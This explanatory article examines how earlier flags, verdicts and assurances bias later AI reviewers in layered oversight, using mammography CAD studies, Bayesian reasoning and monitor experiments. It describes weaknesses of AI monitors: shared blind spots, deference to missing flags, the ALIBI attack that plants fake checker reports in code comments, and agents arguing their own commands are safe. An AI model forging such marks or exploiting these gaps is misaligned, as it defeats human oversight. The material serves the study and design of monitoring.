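# How earlier flags and verdicts bias AI reviewers in layered oversight

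## Layered review and the marks reviewers leave

Layered review means passing the same item through several reviewers in turn, usually the cheapest first. Many of these reviewers are now large language models (LLMs), which check written answers, software changes and the actions of other AI systems. People see only part of what the models have checked. A later reviewer often sees what an earlier one concluded, which can help because the earlier reviewer may have noticed something. But if the later reviewer mostly goes along with the earlier one, the organisation has only one independent judgment when it believes it has two.

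### A pipeline with three reviewers

A company's coding agents, language models that run commands and edit files for a user, might attempt 10,000 actions in a day. A fast, cheap model screens every action and flags those that look dangerous. A slower, stronger model then reviews all 10,000 and can see the flags, and a human decides whenever the two models disagree. One of the actions is a command to delete a batch of branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. The user had asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

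The company is invented, but the branch deletion comes from a real incident log. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on that log and describes a similar pipeline. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier model reviews each command in place of the user. A fast pass gives a single yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. A second pass runs only if the first one blocks, and in it the model reasons step by step before deciding. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to step in.

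Anthropic ran this pipeline on 10,000 real commands from its own staff. The fast pass alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless commands, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the fast pass alone missed 6.6% and the two passes together missed 17%, so the reasoning pass released some actions that the fast pass had rightly stopped.

Auto mode also differs from the invented company in that its reasoning pass never reviews an action that the fast pass let through. Many pipelines work this way because of cost, and sometimes privacy. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give both reasons for not having people read the traffic that automatic classifiers don't flag.

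Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a reviewer catches, and specificity is the share of sound items that it clears. Suppose that 100 of the company's 10,000 actions are harmful, and that the fast model flags 90 of them along with 800 of the 9,900 sound ones. Its sensitivity is 90/100, or 90%, and its specificity is 9,100/9,900, or about 92%. (Anthropic's percentages are false-negative rates, which are one minus sensitivity, and false-positive rates, which are one minus specificity.) The stronger model therefore receives 890 flagged actions, most of them sound, and ten harmful actions with no flag.

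### What a mark looks like

A mark is anything an earlier reviewer leaves on an item for a later one to see. An alarm is a mark saying that something is wrong, with the item as a whole or at a particular place in it. An assurance is a mark saying that someone has checked the item, or the place, and found it fine. The branch deletion could carry any of these:

| Form of mark | Example on the branch deletion |
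|---|---|
| Flag | "Suspicious" |
| Highlight | A box around the part of the command that names the shared server |
| Score | Harm: 7 out of 10 |
| Verdict | "Block" |
| Note | "User asked for a clean-up but named no branches" |
| Assurance | "Checked: all of these branches are out of use" |

Working tools mix these forms. The reviewer described in Anthropic's *Code Review* examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code. It comments on individual lines, labels each finding by severity, and adds a summary. If it finds no issues, it reports that, which is an assurance about the whole change. Assurances can also be much narrower. For an experiment in *Trusting the Tool* on models that look for security holes, Liu and Gao (2026) built a program that lists, for each risky operation in a piece of code, which safety checks always run before it and what the code fails to guarantee.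 A model that reads this list gets both alarms and assurances, each about a named operation.

A reviewer can also learn from the absence of a mark. The company's fast model left 9,110 actions unflagged, and ten of them are harmful. That is about one in 900, compared with one in 100 among all the actions. A missing flag is therefore evidence that an action is safe, provided that the fast model checked it.

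A later reviewer often cannot tell why an earlier one left no comment on a piece of code. A repository owner can instruct Anthropic's code reviewer to skip generated files, to post at most five minor findings, or to hold back new minor findings after its first review of a change. A run that crashes or times out also posts no findings. The run's title records the failure, but a reviewer who reads only the comments cannot distinguish any of these cases from clean code.

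### How marks reach the next reviewer

Some designers pass marks on deliberately. Cursor's *Bugbot*, another automatic code reviewer, reads the existing comments on a pull request to avoid duplicates and "build on prior feedback". In the monitoring system of Sumers and colleagues, the mark is a summary that the next model reads instead of the original interaction. One model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), into a few hundred. Another model reads hundreds of these summaries together, writes a report on the overall pattern of use and assigns a level of harm, which decides what people review. Human reviewers also start from this report. If they agree that it points to misuse, they read the interactions it cites and a random sample of the user's others.

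Marks also reach reviewers through ordinary working context. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) study AI judges that decide whether an agent completed its task and have tools to inspect the files and databases it worked on. They note that a judge's prompt usually already contains something about the run: a human reviewer's note, a label from a cheaper first screen, or a scoring guide written with a particular failure in mind.

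In other systems, nobody decided that the mark should count as evidence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes how an old score can stay in a model's context window, the text it can see when it answers. A writing system may send a draft back for revision and store the attempt number and previous score as bookkeeping. The judge then sees these records along with the revised draft. The old score may be the judge's own, from an earlier round of self-evaluation.

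Whoever produces the item under review can forge a mark. Liu and Gao cite ALIBI, an attack that hides vulnerable code from AI reviewers by putting fake reports from checking tools in the code's comments. An agent that explains why its own command is safe is doing a milder version of this. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool outputs from what its auto-mode classifier reads, leaving only the user's messages and the commands themselves.

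### Reviewing with and without the marks

Review is blind when the reviewer can't see earlier marks on an item, and exposed when the reviewer can. Pipelines can also fall between the two. In auto mode, the reasoning pass gets the same prompt as the fast pass except for the closing instruction, so its prompt contains no flag, but it receives only actions that were flagged.

Deference is how far a reviewer's verdict moves towards a mark, relative to the verdict the same reviewer gives without seeing it. Measuring it requires comparing blind and exposed review. Agreement alone is weak evidence of deference, since two reviewers may agree because both are right.

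When the marks are wrong or missing, deference produces two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following a wrong mark, as when the company's fast model flags a harmless file copy and the stronger model blocks it because of the flag. A reviewer makes an error of omission by missing a real problem because nobody marked it. For example, the fast model doesn't flag the branch deletion, and the stronger model, which would have stopped it in blind review, allows it. A false assurance blurs the distinction slightly, because a reviewer who accepts "checked and safe" on a harmful action has followed a wrong mark, but the result looks like any other miss from outside.

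The two terms come from research on pilots. According to *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues introduced them in a 1998 study of simulated flight, along with the phrase "automation bias". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on automated aids and to discount information that contradicts them. Alberdi and colleagues use a test that is easier to apply, which is whether a person makes more errors with the aid than without it.

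Anchoring is the effect of a number on a later estimate, even when the number carries no information. Tversky and Kahneman described it in the 1970s. In their best-known demonstration, as retold by Kapetanovic and colleagues, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

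The two ideas overlap, but they involve different errors. A screening tool is usually right, so people have reason to rely on it, and their error is relying on it too much. With a wheel of fortune, any reliance is an error because the result gives them no reason to rely on it.

### Why radiology is a useful comparison

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a human reader. Versions for mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, have been available since 1998. In the usual procedure, the reader first interprets the mammogram without the software, then turns it on, checks the areas it marks, and revises the first assessment if needed. The marks, which radiologists call prompts, are meant only to draw attention. The reader still decides whether a marked area looks like cancer and whether to recall the patient for more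 tests.

*The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) observed readers at work and found that they cared a good deal about what a prompt "meant" and tried to explain why the software had placed it. Missing prompts matter too. Manufacturers tune CAD to miss few cancers, so it produces many false prompts (alarms where there is no problem), and one study counted about two prompts per patient. Because so many prompts are false, readers may give more weight to an unmarked image than to a marked one. The 1998 product labelling warned users not to be "dissuaded from working up a finding" because the device had left the site unmarked, a warning that makes sense only if readers draw conclusions from missing prompts.

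Deference is usually easier to measure in radiology than in a company's review pipeline. Biopsies establish which patients had cancer and where, so researchers can score each reading against the truth. The prompts are recorded, and the same people can read the same images with and without them. In a British trial, 50 experienced readers each read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with prompts and once without, in random order. Alberdi and colleagues later divided the cancers into three groups: those the software had prompted correctly, those where it had prompted only the wrong places, and those it had not prompted at all. The cancers with no prompt are unmarked findings, which are real problems that the earlier reviewer left unmarked. They correspond to the ten harmful actions that the company's fast model failed to flag.

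The similarity of the tasks also supports the comparison. Alberdi and his co-authors borrowed from aviation, arguing that a pilot watching a display and a radiologist reading an X-ray are both looking for a rare target in a complicated scene, where misses and false alarms both do harm. Screening agents' actions fits that description well enough. Liu and Gao extend the comparison to LLMs, saying that an LLM reading a tool's output is in the position of the human user.

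### Where the comparison breaks down

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where the experimenters replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the AI classifier's rate did not change with session length.

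Models also don't search images with their eyes, as radiologists do. Alberdi and his colleagues suspect that false prompts draw a radiologist's gaze to unimportant areas and leave less time for the rest, and that some readers become less vigilant when software is helping. Errors with these causes are a poor guide to how models behave. But the same researchers also suggest that a reader who has already noticed something ambiguous may take the absence of a prompt as a reason to dismiss it. This effect could well carry over to models, because it requires only that a reviewer give weight to another's opinion.

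Experimenters can also rerun a model with no memory of earlier runs. A radiologist may remember an image from a previous reading, and shuffling the order cannot entirely rule that out, so the evidence on models can be cleaner in this respect than the evidence on people. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 100 separate calls for each combination of model, task, prompt and randomness setting. Brown and colleagues had the judge assess each item three times without an added note and three times with it, then compared the majority verdicts, so that chance differences between runs were less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the note.

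But clearing the memory also removes experience. Radiologists who work with one CAD tool for years learn something about where it fails. As Alberdi and his colleagues point out, they also learn that the tool is usually right, which may make them rely on it more. A model starts each call without this history unless someone writes it into the prompt.

Marks in text also differ from marks on an X-ray in what they can contain, which probably matters. A CAD prompt is a shape on a picture and contains no argument. A language model receives the item, the mark and its own instructions as text, and the mark may include a claim to authority. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, for example, the note attributed its verdict to "a domain expert". Radiology offers little evidence on how a reviewer handles such claims.

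It is also harder to establish whether a reviewer's verdict was correct. No test comparable to a biopsy can settle whether "clean up old branches" covered the ones on the shared server. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Researchers who test AI reviewers mostly choose tasks with answers they can check, such as comparing code before and after a security fix, and these may not be the tasks where earlier marks influence reviewers most.

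Finally, a third of the cases in the British trial were cancers, a far higher share than any screening service sees, and Alberdi and his colleagues think the strength of automation bias probably depends on how common real problems are. It would be unwise to apply percentages from radiologists to models, but a pipeline like the invented company's gives its stronger model the chance to make all the same kinds of error.

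## How much an earlier mark should count

Bayes' rule gives how much an earlier mark should change a reviewer's estimate that an item is harmful, and a reviewer who changes it more than that defers too much. The rule is simplest in odds. Odds of 1:99 mean one harmful item for every 99 sound ones, or a 1% chance that an item is harmful. For new evidence, the reviewer multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which that evidence appears on harmful items divided by the rate on sound ones.

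### What a flag and a missing flag are worth

The invented company again has 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, but now uses a weaker fast model that catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A flag is then eight times as common on harmful actions as on sound ones, so it raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 8:99, a 7.5% chance. The model leaves 20% of harmful actions and 90% of sound ones unflagged, so the absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 2/9 and lowers the chance of harm to about 0.2%. The counts give the same results, with 80 harmful and 990 sound actions flagged, and 20 harmful and 8,910 sound ones unflagged.

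The stronger model should therefore defer to some extent, both to flags and to their absence. In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) borrow two terms from earlier work on warning systems: compliance, which is acting because an alarm came, and reliance, which is holding back because none did. Whether a flag or its absence deserves more weight depends on how the makers tuned the first stage. If a tool catches 90% of real problems but also flags 70% of sound items, a flag raises the odds of a real problem by a factor of only 1.3, while a missing flag cuts them to a third.

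In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues warn that telling mammogram readers to disregard both the prompts from CAD software and the absence of prompts could be "normatively incorrect", meaning that readers who obeyed would make worse decisions. They also doubt that readers could obey, since the reaction to a missing prompt may be involuntary.

These factors hold only if the first stage checked every action. If the fast model had crashed on half of the actions and nobody had recorded which half, 60 harmful and 9,405 sound actions would carry no flag. The chance of harm in an unflagged action would then be 0.6%, nearly three times as high as if the model had checked them all.

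A mark unrelated to the item, like the number from the wheel of fortune, has a likelihood ratio of 1. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew the prior scores they showed to their AI judges at random, so those scores also had a ratio of 1. But the prompt presented them as real earlier evaluations, which would have been some evidence about the item. So the researchers conclude only that the judgments were not independent of the scores, and do not claim that the models knowingly followed random numbers.

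Under Bayes' rule, a mark should usually get partial weight, but some models may give it full weight or none. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), AI judges used documents' texts and a record to decide whether the documents were current. When the record had a gap, the judges missed faults that they caught from the texts alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, three judges recovered most or all of the lost catches, though one judge's recovery was not statistically significant. Their false alarms also returned to about the text-only level. The three had apparently switched from the record to the texts instead of weighing the two item by item. The test used only 24 pairs, and a fourth judge hardly changed.

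### Why a rational reviewer can miss more with the marks in view

A reviewer also needs a threshold for acting. Suppose the company regards letting a harmful action through as 50 times as bad as blocking a sound one. The stronger model should then block whenever the odds of harm exceed 1:50. Suppose it also finds evidence that multiplies the odds that the branch deletion is harmful by 5, perhaps because the user never mentioned the shared server. In blind review the odds are 5:99, or about 1:20, and it blocks the command. In exposed review the missing flag lowers the odds to about 1:89, and it allows the command. If the deletion was harmful, this is an error of omission caused by the missing flag. Allowing such actions is still the right policy, because 89 out of every 90 are sound.

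Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance". They think people are too quick to blame complacency when an operator misses something that a computer also missed. They describe a second cause of such misses. A sensitive tool leads readers to recall more patients, but a screening service can handle only so many recalls, so readers may reasonably demand stronger evidence before recalling a patient whose images have no prompt. They could then miss fewer cancers overall but still miss some that they would have caught unaided. A few extra misses on unmarked items therefore don't prove that a reviewer defers too much.

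How much reviewers should rely on an earlier mark also depends on how common harm is. In a test set where a third of the items are harmful, as in the British CAD trial, the same missing flag would leave a 10% chance of harm instead of 0.2%. Reviewers who bring their everyday work habits to such a test will look more careless than they are at work.

### What exposure costs when either stage can catch an item

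Suppose the company stops an action if either model objects, and the fast model misses 20 of the 100 harmful actions. If the stronger model reviews without seeing the flags and misses 20% of harmful actions, regardless of whether the fast model flagged them, both models miss 4 of the 100. If seeing that an action is unflagged raises the stronger model's miss rate on such actions to 50%, both miss 10. Catching more of the flagged actions can't offset this, because the fast model has already stopped them. In this design, showing the flags can help stop more harmful actions only if the stronger model then examines unflagged actions more closely, but a missing flag suggests that an action needs less scrutiny.

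But exposure may also reduce wrongful blocks. Suppose the stronger model wrongly blocks 10% of the unflagged sound actions in blind review and 2% in exposed review. Exposure then spares about 713 sound actions but lets through six more harmful ones, which is about 119 spared for each extra miss. This trade is worth making if the company considers one miss as bad as 50 wrongful blocks, but not if it considers one as bad as 500. A company that added the second stage mainly to catch what the first one misses is probably closer to 500.

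### Shared difficulty

The figure of 4 assumes that the actions the fast model misses are no harder than the others for the stronger model. Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s by having separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews this work. In one of the best-known experiments, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found that versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Still, systems of three versions that needed two to be right were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some did worse than some single versions.

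Eckhardt and Lee explained the joint failures by pointing out that some inputs are harder than others. Their argument applies equally to reviewers. Let m₁(x) be the probability that the first reviewer misses a harmful item x, and m₂(x) the probability that the second one does. If both review blind, neither verdict affects the other, so the probability that both miss x is m₁(x) × m₂(x). Averaging this over all harmful items gives:

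joint miss rate = (average of m₁) × (average of m₂) + covariance of m₁ and m₂

The covariance is positive if the two reviewers tend to miss the same items, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. If the reviewers have identical strengths and weaknesses, it equals the variance of m across items, which is never negative. The same formula gives the rate at which both reviewers wrongly flag a sound item. This rate matters in Anthropic's auto mode, where both passes must flag an item to block it.

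The effect can be large. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of its inputs on average. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs. Because the failures are concentrated on a few hard inputs, the programs fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

In the company example, suppose 80 of the harmful actions are easy to catch, so each model misses 5% of them, and 20 are hard, so each misses 80%. Each model still misses 20% overall. The table compares this case with the earlier ones and with one where each model has its own set of 20 hard actions.

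| Second review | Which actions are hard | Harmful actions that both models miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | All equally hard | 4 |
| Exposed, with a 50% miss rate on unflagged actions | All equally hard | 10 |
| Blind | The same 20 for both models | 13 |
| Blind | A different 20 for each model | About 2 |

Here shared difficulty does more damage than the missing flags did, and hiding the flags doesn't reduce it. The last row shows why a different kind of second reviewer is attractive. But Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, and they warn that a partner with different weaknesses may also be less reliable overall.

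AI judges seem to share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 cases in which a decision model, a cheaper type of judge, was confidently wrong. LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with 50.3% expected from how often they gave that answer elsewhere. Some of these apparent errors may reflect doubtful labels, because human raters disagreed about most of the cases that several of them scored. But the LLM judges also repeated errors on cases where the raters were unanimous, and disagreement can't explain those.

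Shared difficulty also changes how much a missing flag should count. In the third row of the table, the fast model leaves 80% of hard harmful actions unflagged. If it also leaves 90% of comparable sound actions unflagged, a missing flag on a hard action is almost no evidence that the action is sound, because it multiplies the odds of harm by about 0.9. On an easy action, a missing flag cuts those odds to one eighteenth of what they were. A reviewer who applies the average factor of 2/9 to every action will rely too much on missing flags for hard actions, and most of the harmful actions that the fast model missed are hard.

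### Telling difficulty from influence

Blind review removes the influence of marks but leaves shared difficulty in place, so a company needs to know which of the two is causing its misses. Verdicts from exposed review can't show this by themselves. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, consider a natural measure of influence, which is how often a reader misses cancers the software didn't prompt, minus how often the reader misses cancers it did. But a large gap can appear without any influence. In the third row of the table, the stronger model misses 13 of the 20 unflagged harmful actions (65%) and only 7 of the 80 flagged ones (9%), although it has never seen a flag. Because a gap can have other causes, Strigini and colleagues prefer to call their measure a "coherence index", which doesn't imply a cause.

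The distinction affects what is worth improving. In an example with invented but realistic numbers, the gap is 4 percentage points for easy cancers and 50 for difficult ones, which make up a tenth of the total. Readers using the software miss 18.9% of all cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to fail on easy cancers would lower this only to 18.7%, but the same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. This calculation works only if the gap reflects the prompts' influence on readers, because better prompts won't help readers whose decisions never depended on them.

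Researchers need blind verdicts on the same items to separate the two causes. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers did unexpectedly badly on a set of images rich in cancers that the software had missed. The software's output might have misled them, or the cancers might simply have been hard to see. The researchers then gave the same images without prompts to 19 other readers and concluded that both explanations were partly right.

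### Counting the same flag twice

Showing the stronger model an earlier flag can also lead an aggregator, which may be a program or a person, to count that flag twice. Suppose the odds that an action is harmful start at 1:99, the fast model's flag multiplies them by 8, and the stronger model's own evidence multiplies them by 5. The stronger model sees the flag, correctly arrives at odds of 40:99, and reports a 29% chance of harm. If the aggregator treats the flag and this report as separate pieces of evidence, it multiplies by 8 again, gets 320:99, and reports 76% without any new evidence about the action.

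If the stronger model had reviewed blind, it would have reported odds of 5:99, or about 5%. The aggregator could then have multiplied those odds by 8 and reached the correct 29%.

Counting a missing flag twice makes an aggregator underestimate the chance of harm. With the same evidence from the stronger model but no flag, the correct chance is 1.1%, but the double count gives 0.25%.

The error grows with the number of reviewers. Three reviewers who see the flag and find nothing of their own will each report 7.5%, and an aggregator that treats these as three separate findings will arrive at 84%. Reviewers who read one another's verdicts in turn can make the same mistake without an aggregator, which is one way an information cascade can start. A record of who made each claim and whether anyone verified it, known as provenance, would show the aggregator that all three reports rest on one flag.

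### Measuring deference

In the basic experiment, a reviewer judges the same item with no mark, with a true mark and with a false mark. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), AI judges chose between two summaries with labels for the type of system behind each one, and the labels were absent, correct or swapped. The paper adds two more conditions. In one, a badge that sounded credible but carried no information replaced the labels, and in the other, the labels were swapped at first and then corrected. In most tests the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same meaning, so the researchers could attribute a shift towards a label to the label itself. They used only five small open models and reported no confidence intervals, so the design is more useful than the exact results.

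Such experiments yield several measures of deference, and Kapetanovic and colleagues provide an example of each. They had GPT-4.1 review messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns against content rules. People supplied the correct labels, and an earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors in blind review but only 11.3% when its prompt included the old label and a note that this was a repeat attempt. The difference consists of blocked corrections, which are errors the reviewer would correct in blind review but leaves unchanged when it sees the old label and note.

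The classifier had labelled another 219 messages correctly, and the researchers chose a wrong label to show GPT-4.1 for each one. GPT-4.1 was right about 167 of them in blind review. When shown the wrong label, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167, an induced error rate of 10%. Across all 219 messages, its agreement with the chosen wrong label rose from 11.4% in blind review to 18.7%, a shift of 7.3 percentage points towards the mark. The 18.7% alone would overstate deference, because GPT-4.1 often picked the same wrong label without seeing it.

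Reviewers also change their verdicts by chance. In the British trial, a reader's two decisions on the same case differed about 28% of the time, and Alberdi and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause. Chance especially affects counts of induced errors, because these counts include only items that the reviewer first judged correctly. Some of those verdicts were lucky, and some would go wrong on a second attempt even without a mark. Liu and Gao rejected an analysis based on such switches after finding that neutral changes to the prompt produced about as many. A second blind run would show how many switches to expect by chance. Chance has less effect on the shift across all items, because lucky and unlucky verdicts tend to cancel out.

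The true mark tests whether the reviewer can tell good marks from bad ones. Liu and Gao use it as their baseline. For vulnerable code, they take the share of "safe" verdicts when the model sees a false assurance and subtract the share when it sees true notes about the same operations. Both prompts contain notes in the same place, so the difference comes from the notes being false. A negative result means that the false assurance backfired, making the model less likely to call the code safe. This measure is narrower than deference because it leaves out any effect that true and false notes share. Measuring that shared effect requires the blind verdict.

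Accuracy alone can be misleading when a reviewer already flags nearly everything. Suppose one reviewer wrongly flags 95% of sound code in blind review and another wrongly flags 40%. If both obey every false alarm, the first loses 5 points of accuracy on sound code and the second loses 60, so the first looks far more resistant. This matters in practice because one of the models Liu and Gao tested cleared only 31% of the repaired functions even when the notes were true. They therefore measure how much a model's verdicts move towards the mark, which also lets them compare alarms with assurances. But they acknowledge that this measure still depends on how far the verdicts could move, so it helps to report the blind rate alongside it.

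Ratios can mislead too, because a high one can look like almost complete deference even when verdicts shift only modestly. Tapwal and colleagues also report the proportion of all movement in a judge's verdicts that goes towards the cue. When they padded one summary with redundant text and had the judges assess set criteria before deciding, this proportion was between 0.90 and 0.97, but the padded summary's share of the verdicts rose by only 9 to 14 percentage points.

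Researchers can more easily compare a reviewer with Bayes' rule if it reports probabilities. If it puts the chance of harm at 5% in blind review and 29% after seeing a flag, it has multiplied the odds by about 8, and researchers can check whether the flag is strong enough evidence to justify that increase. Researchers who have only verdicts such as "safe" or "block" can tell whether a mark moved the reviewer and whether it caused errors, but usually not whether the reviewer gave it too much weight.

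## What radiologists miss when software leaves a cancer unmarked

Radiologists who use CAD probably miss some cancers they would have found unaided, because the software left those cancers unmarked. Estimates of this effect range from about 2 to 25 percentage points. The low estimate comes from the British trial described earlier, and the high one from a follow-up that used cases chosen because the software had failed on them.

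### A trial with no average effect

Taylor, Champness and colleagues ran the trial at five screening centres (*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, 2005). Their 50 readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Routine screening had found 40 of the 60 cancers and missed the other 20, which a panel identified as misses when it later reviewed the films.

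The prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Without prompts, readers missed 24.7% of cancers and wrongly recalled 18.3% of healthy patients, compared with 24.2% and 18.2% with prompts.

This could mean that readers ignored the prompts, or that gains and losses cancelled out. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) separated the cancers that the software had prompted correctly from the rest. Each column below covers 2,994 decisions.

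| Cancers | Misses without CAD | Misses with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly (45) | 314 | 279 |
| Prompted only in the wrong place, or not at all (15) | 427 | 445 |
| All (60) | 741 | 724 |

Readers' misses fell by 17, from 741 to 724, when they used the software. They would have fallen to 427 if readers had recalled every cancer the software correctly marked and lost none that they had found unaided. Misses fell by 35 among the cancers the software marked and rose by 18 among those it left unmarked, and neither change was significant by itself.

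The verdicts that changed between readings are a clearer sign of CAD's influence. When a reader's two verdicts on a correctly prompted cancer differed, the one made with CAD was right in 147 of 260 pairs (57%). For the other cancers, it was right in 73 of 162 (45%). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. This evidence is only suggestive, because the calculation treats the verdicts as independent even though each reader and each cancer contributed many of them.

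The trial also included few cancers with no prompt anywhere on the images, at most six.

### The same films with and without the software

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's archive, 30 of them cancers. The software had missed 20 of these cancers, or two thirds, compared with a quarter in the trial. It had marked only the wrong places on 11 of the 20 and nothing on the other nine. To disguise the change, the researchers matched the size of the trial's sets, kept the number of correctly marked cancers almost the same, and did not tell readers that the software would perform worse.

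In the first study, 20 readers who had taken part in the trial judged these cases with the software's output. They recalled 52% of the cancers, against 76% with CAD in the trial. The researchers had not planned a comparison without CAD, but this result was so poor that they ran a second study. In it, 19 other readers judged the same films unaided and recalled 68% of the cancers, significantly more than the first group.

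| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked cancers (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy patients with false prompts (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Unmarked healthy patients (18) | 94% | 88% |

A correct decision means recalling a patient with cancer or not recalling a healthy one. The differences were significant for the unmarked cancers, the wrongly marked cancers and the unmarked healthy patients. All 20 readers with CAD failed to recall the same two patients with cancer. Of the 19 readers without CAD, six recalled one of these patients and four recalled the other.

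### Separating difficulty from influence

The readers in the second study never saw the software's marks, yet they found 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly and only 46% of those it had left unmarked. The cancers the software missed were therefore harder for people too, the shared difficulty described earlier. Comparing the two groups of readers on the same unmarked cancers shows the software's influence, since 46% of decisions were correct without CAD and only 21% were correct with it.

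Missing marks can explain only part of the first study's 60-point gap between 81% and 21%, because the gap was 44 points even among readers who saw no marks. The 25-point difference on unmarked cancers may also have more than one cause, since the readers with CAD did 9 points worse on the correctly marked cancers too, though that difference was not significant. If they did worse there because they were generally less inclined to recall patients, the missing marks could account for only about 16 of the 25 points.

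Missing marks also helped readers avoid recalling healthy patients. In the trial, wrongful recalls of unmarked healthy patients fell from 15.5% without CAD to 9.7% with it. This was the only significant change in error rates that Alberdi and colleagues found when they divided the cases by the software's output. In the follow-up, readers with CAD recalled unmarked patients about half as often as readers without it, whether the patient had cancer (21% against 46%) or not (6% against 12%). We would expect this if readers treated a missing mark as evidence of health and wanted stronger evidence before recalling a patient.

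Some shift like this is rational, as the previous section explained. On this test set it was a poor trade, because the average reader missed about two more cancers and recalled about one fewer healthy patient. In real screening, healthy patients vastly outnumber those with cancer, so the same shift would spare many more healthy patients a recall for each cancer missed.

### How far to trust the 25 points

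Some of the cancers may have been invisible on the mammograms. Alberdi and colleagues showed six of the more experienced readers from the second study where each cancer was and asked how many of their colleagues would recall it. Their estimates correlated closely with the actual results (0.84). Based on these readers' comments, the researchers classed six cancers as probably undetectable on a mammogram and repeated the analysis without them. Among the remaining cancers, readers had recalled 33% of the unmarked ones with CAD and 54% without it, still a significant difference. However, four of the six excluded cancers were unmarked, so these percentages are based on only the five unmarked cancers that remained.

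The researchers could not assign readers to the two studies at random, because they planned the second only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, so lower qualifications probably do not explain the CAD group's poor results. But the groups could have differed in other ways, such as their general willingness to recall patients.

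Half of the patients had cancer, an unusually high share, but both groups read the same set, so that alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

The readers with CAD also had good reason to trust the software, because they had used it in the trial, where it was much more reliable. Some seem not to have noticed the change. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire, but four of those thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. The study therefore measures what happens when a familiar tool gets worse without warning. That can happen in practice, but the study probably exaggerates the harm done by a tool whose error rate is stable and known.

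The trial avoids unequal groups because the same people read every case with and without CAD, and it found a much smaller difference than the follow-up did. On the 15 cancers without a correct prompt, readers missed 57.1% unaided and 59.4% with CAD, a difference of 2.3 points that could easily be chance. Most of those cancers had prompts in the wrong place, so the closest comparison in the follow-up is the 13-point difference on wrongly marked cancers, which is still more than five times as large.

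Other research supports the direction of the effect. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe an experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, the radiologists became more sensitive to visible cancers that the software marked and less sensitive to those it left unmarked. It is reasonable to believe that missing marks cause extra misses and that the 25-point figure resulted from unusually unfavourable conditions.

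### Why readers miss unmarked cancers

Alberdi and colleagues proposed that a reader who sees no prompts may relax and stop searching before noticing the cancer, or may notice something ambiguous and dismiss it because the software has not marked it.

Ethnographers who watched readers at work saw the second mechanism directly. Some readers cited a missing prompt as evidence for not recalling a patient. Others cited a prompt as a reason to recall, including one who said of a case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Alberdi and colleagues considered early stopping plausible but reported no evidence of it in the trial or the follow-up.

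The handbook chapter raises another possibility, that readers who know prompts are coming may be slower to decide on a recall when they first look at the films because they expect the software to settle doubtful cases. If the software then leaves a difficult cancer unmarked, nothing leads them to reconsider. They could miss the cancer this way even though the missing prompt never changed a verdict. This would also limit what a service could gain by delaying the marks.

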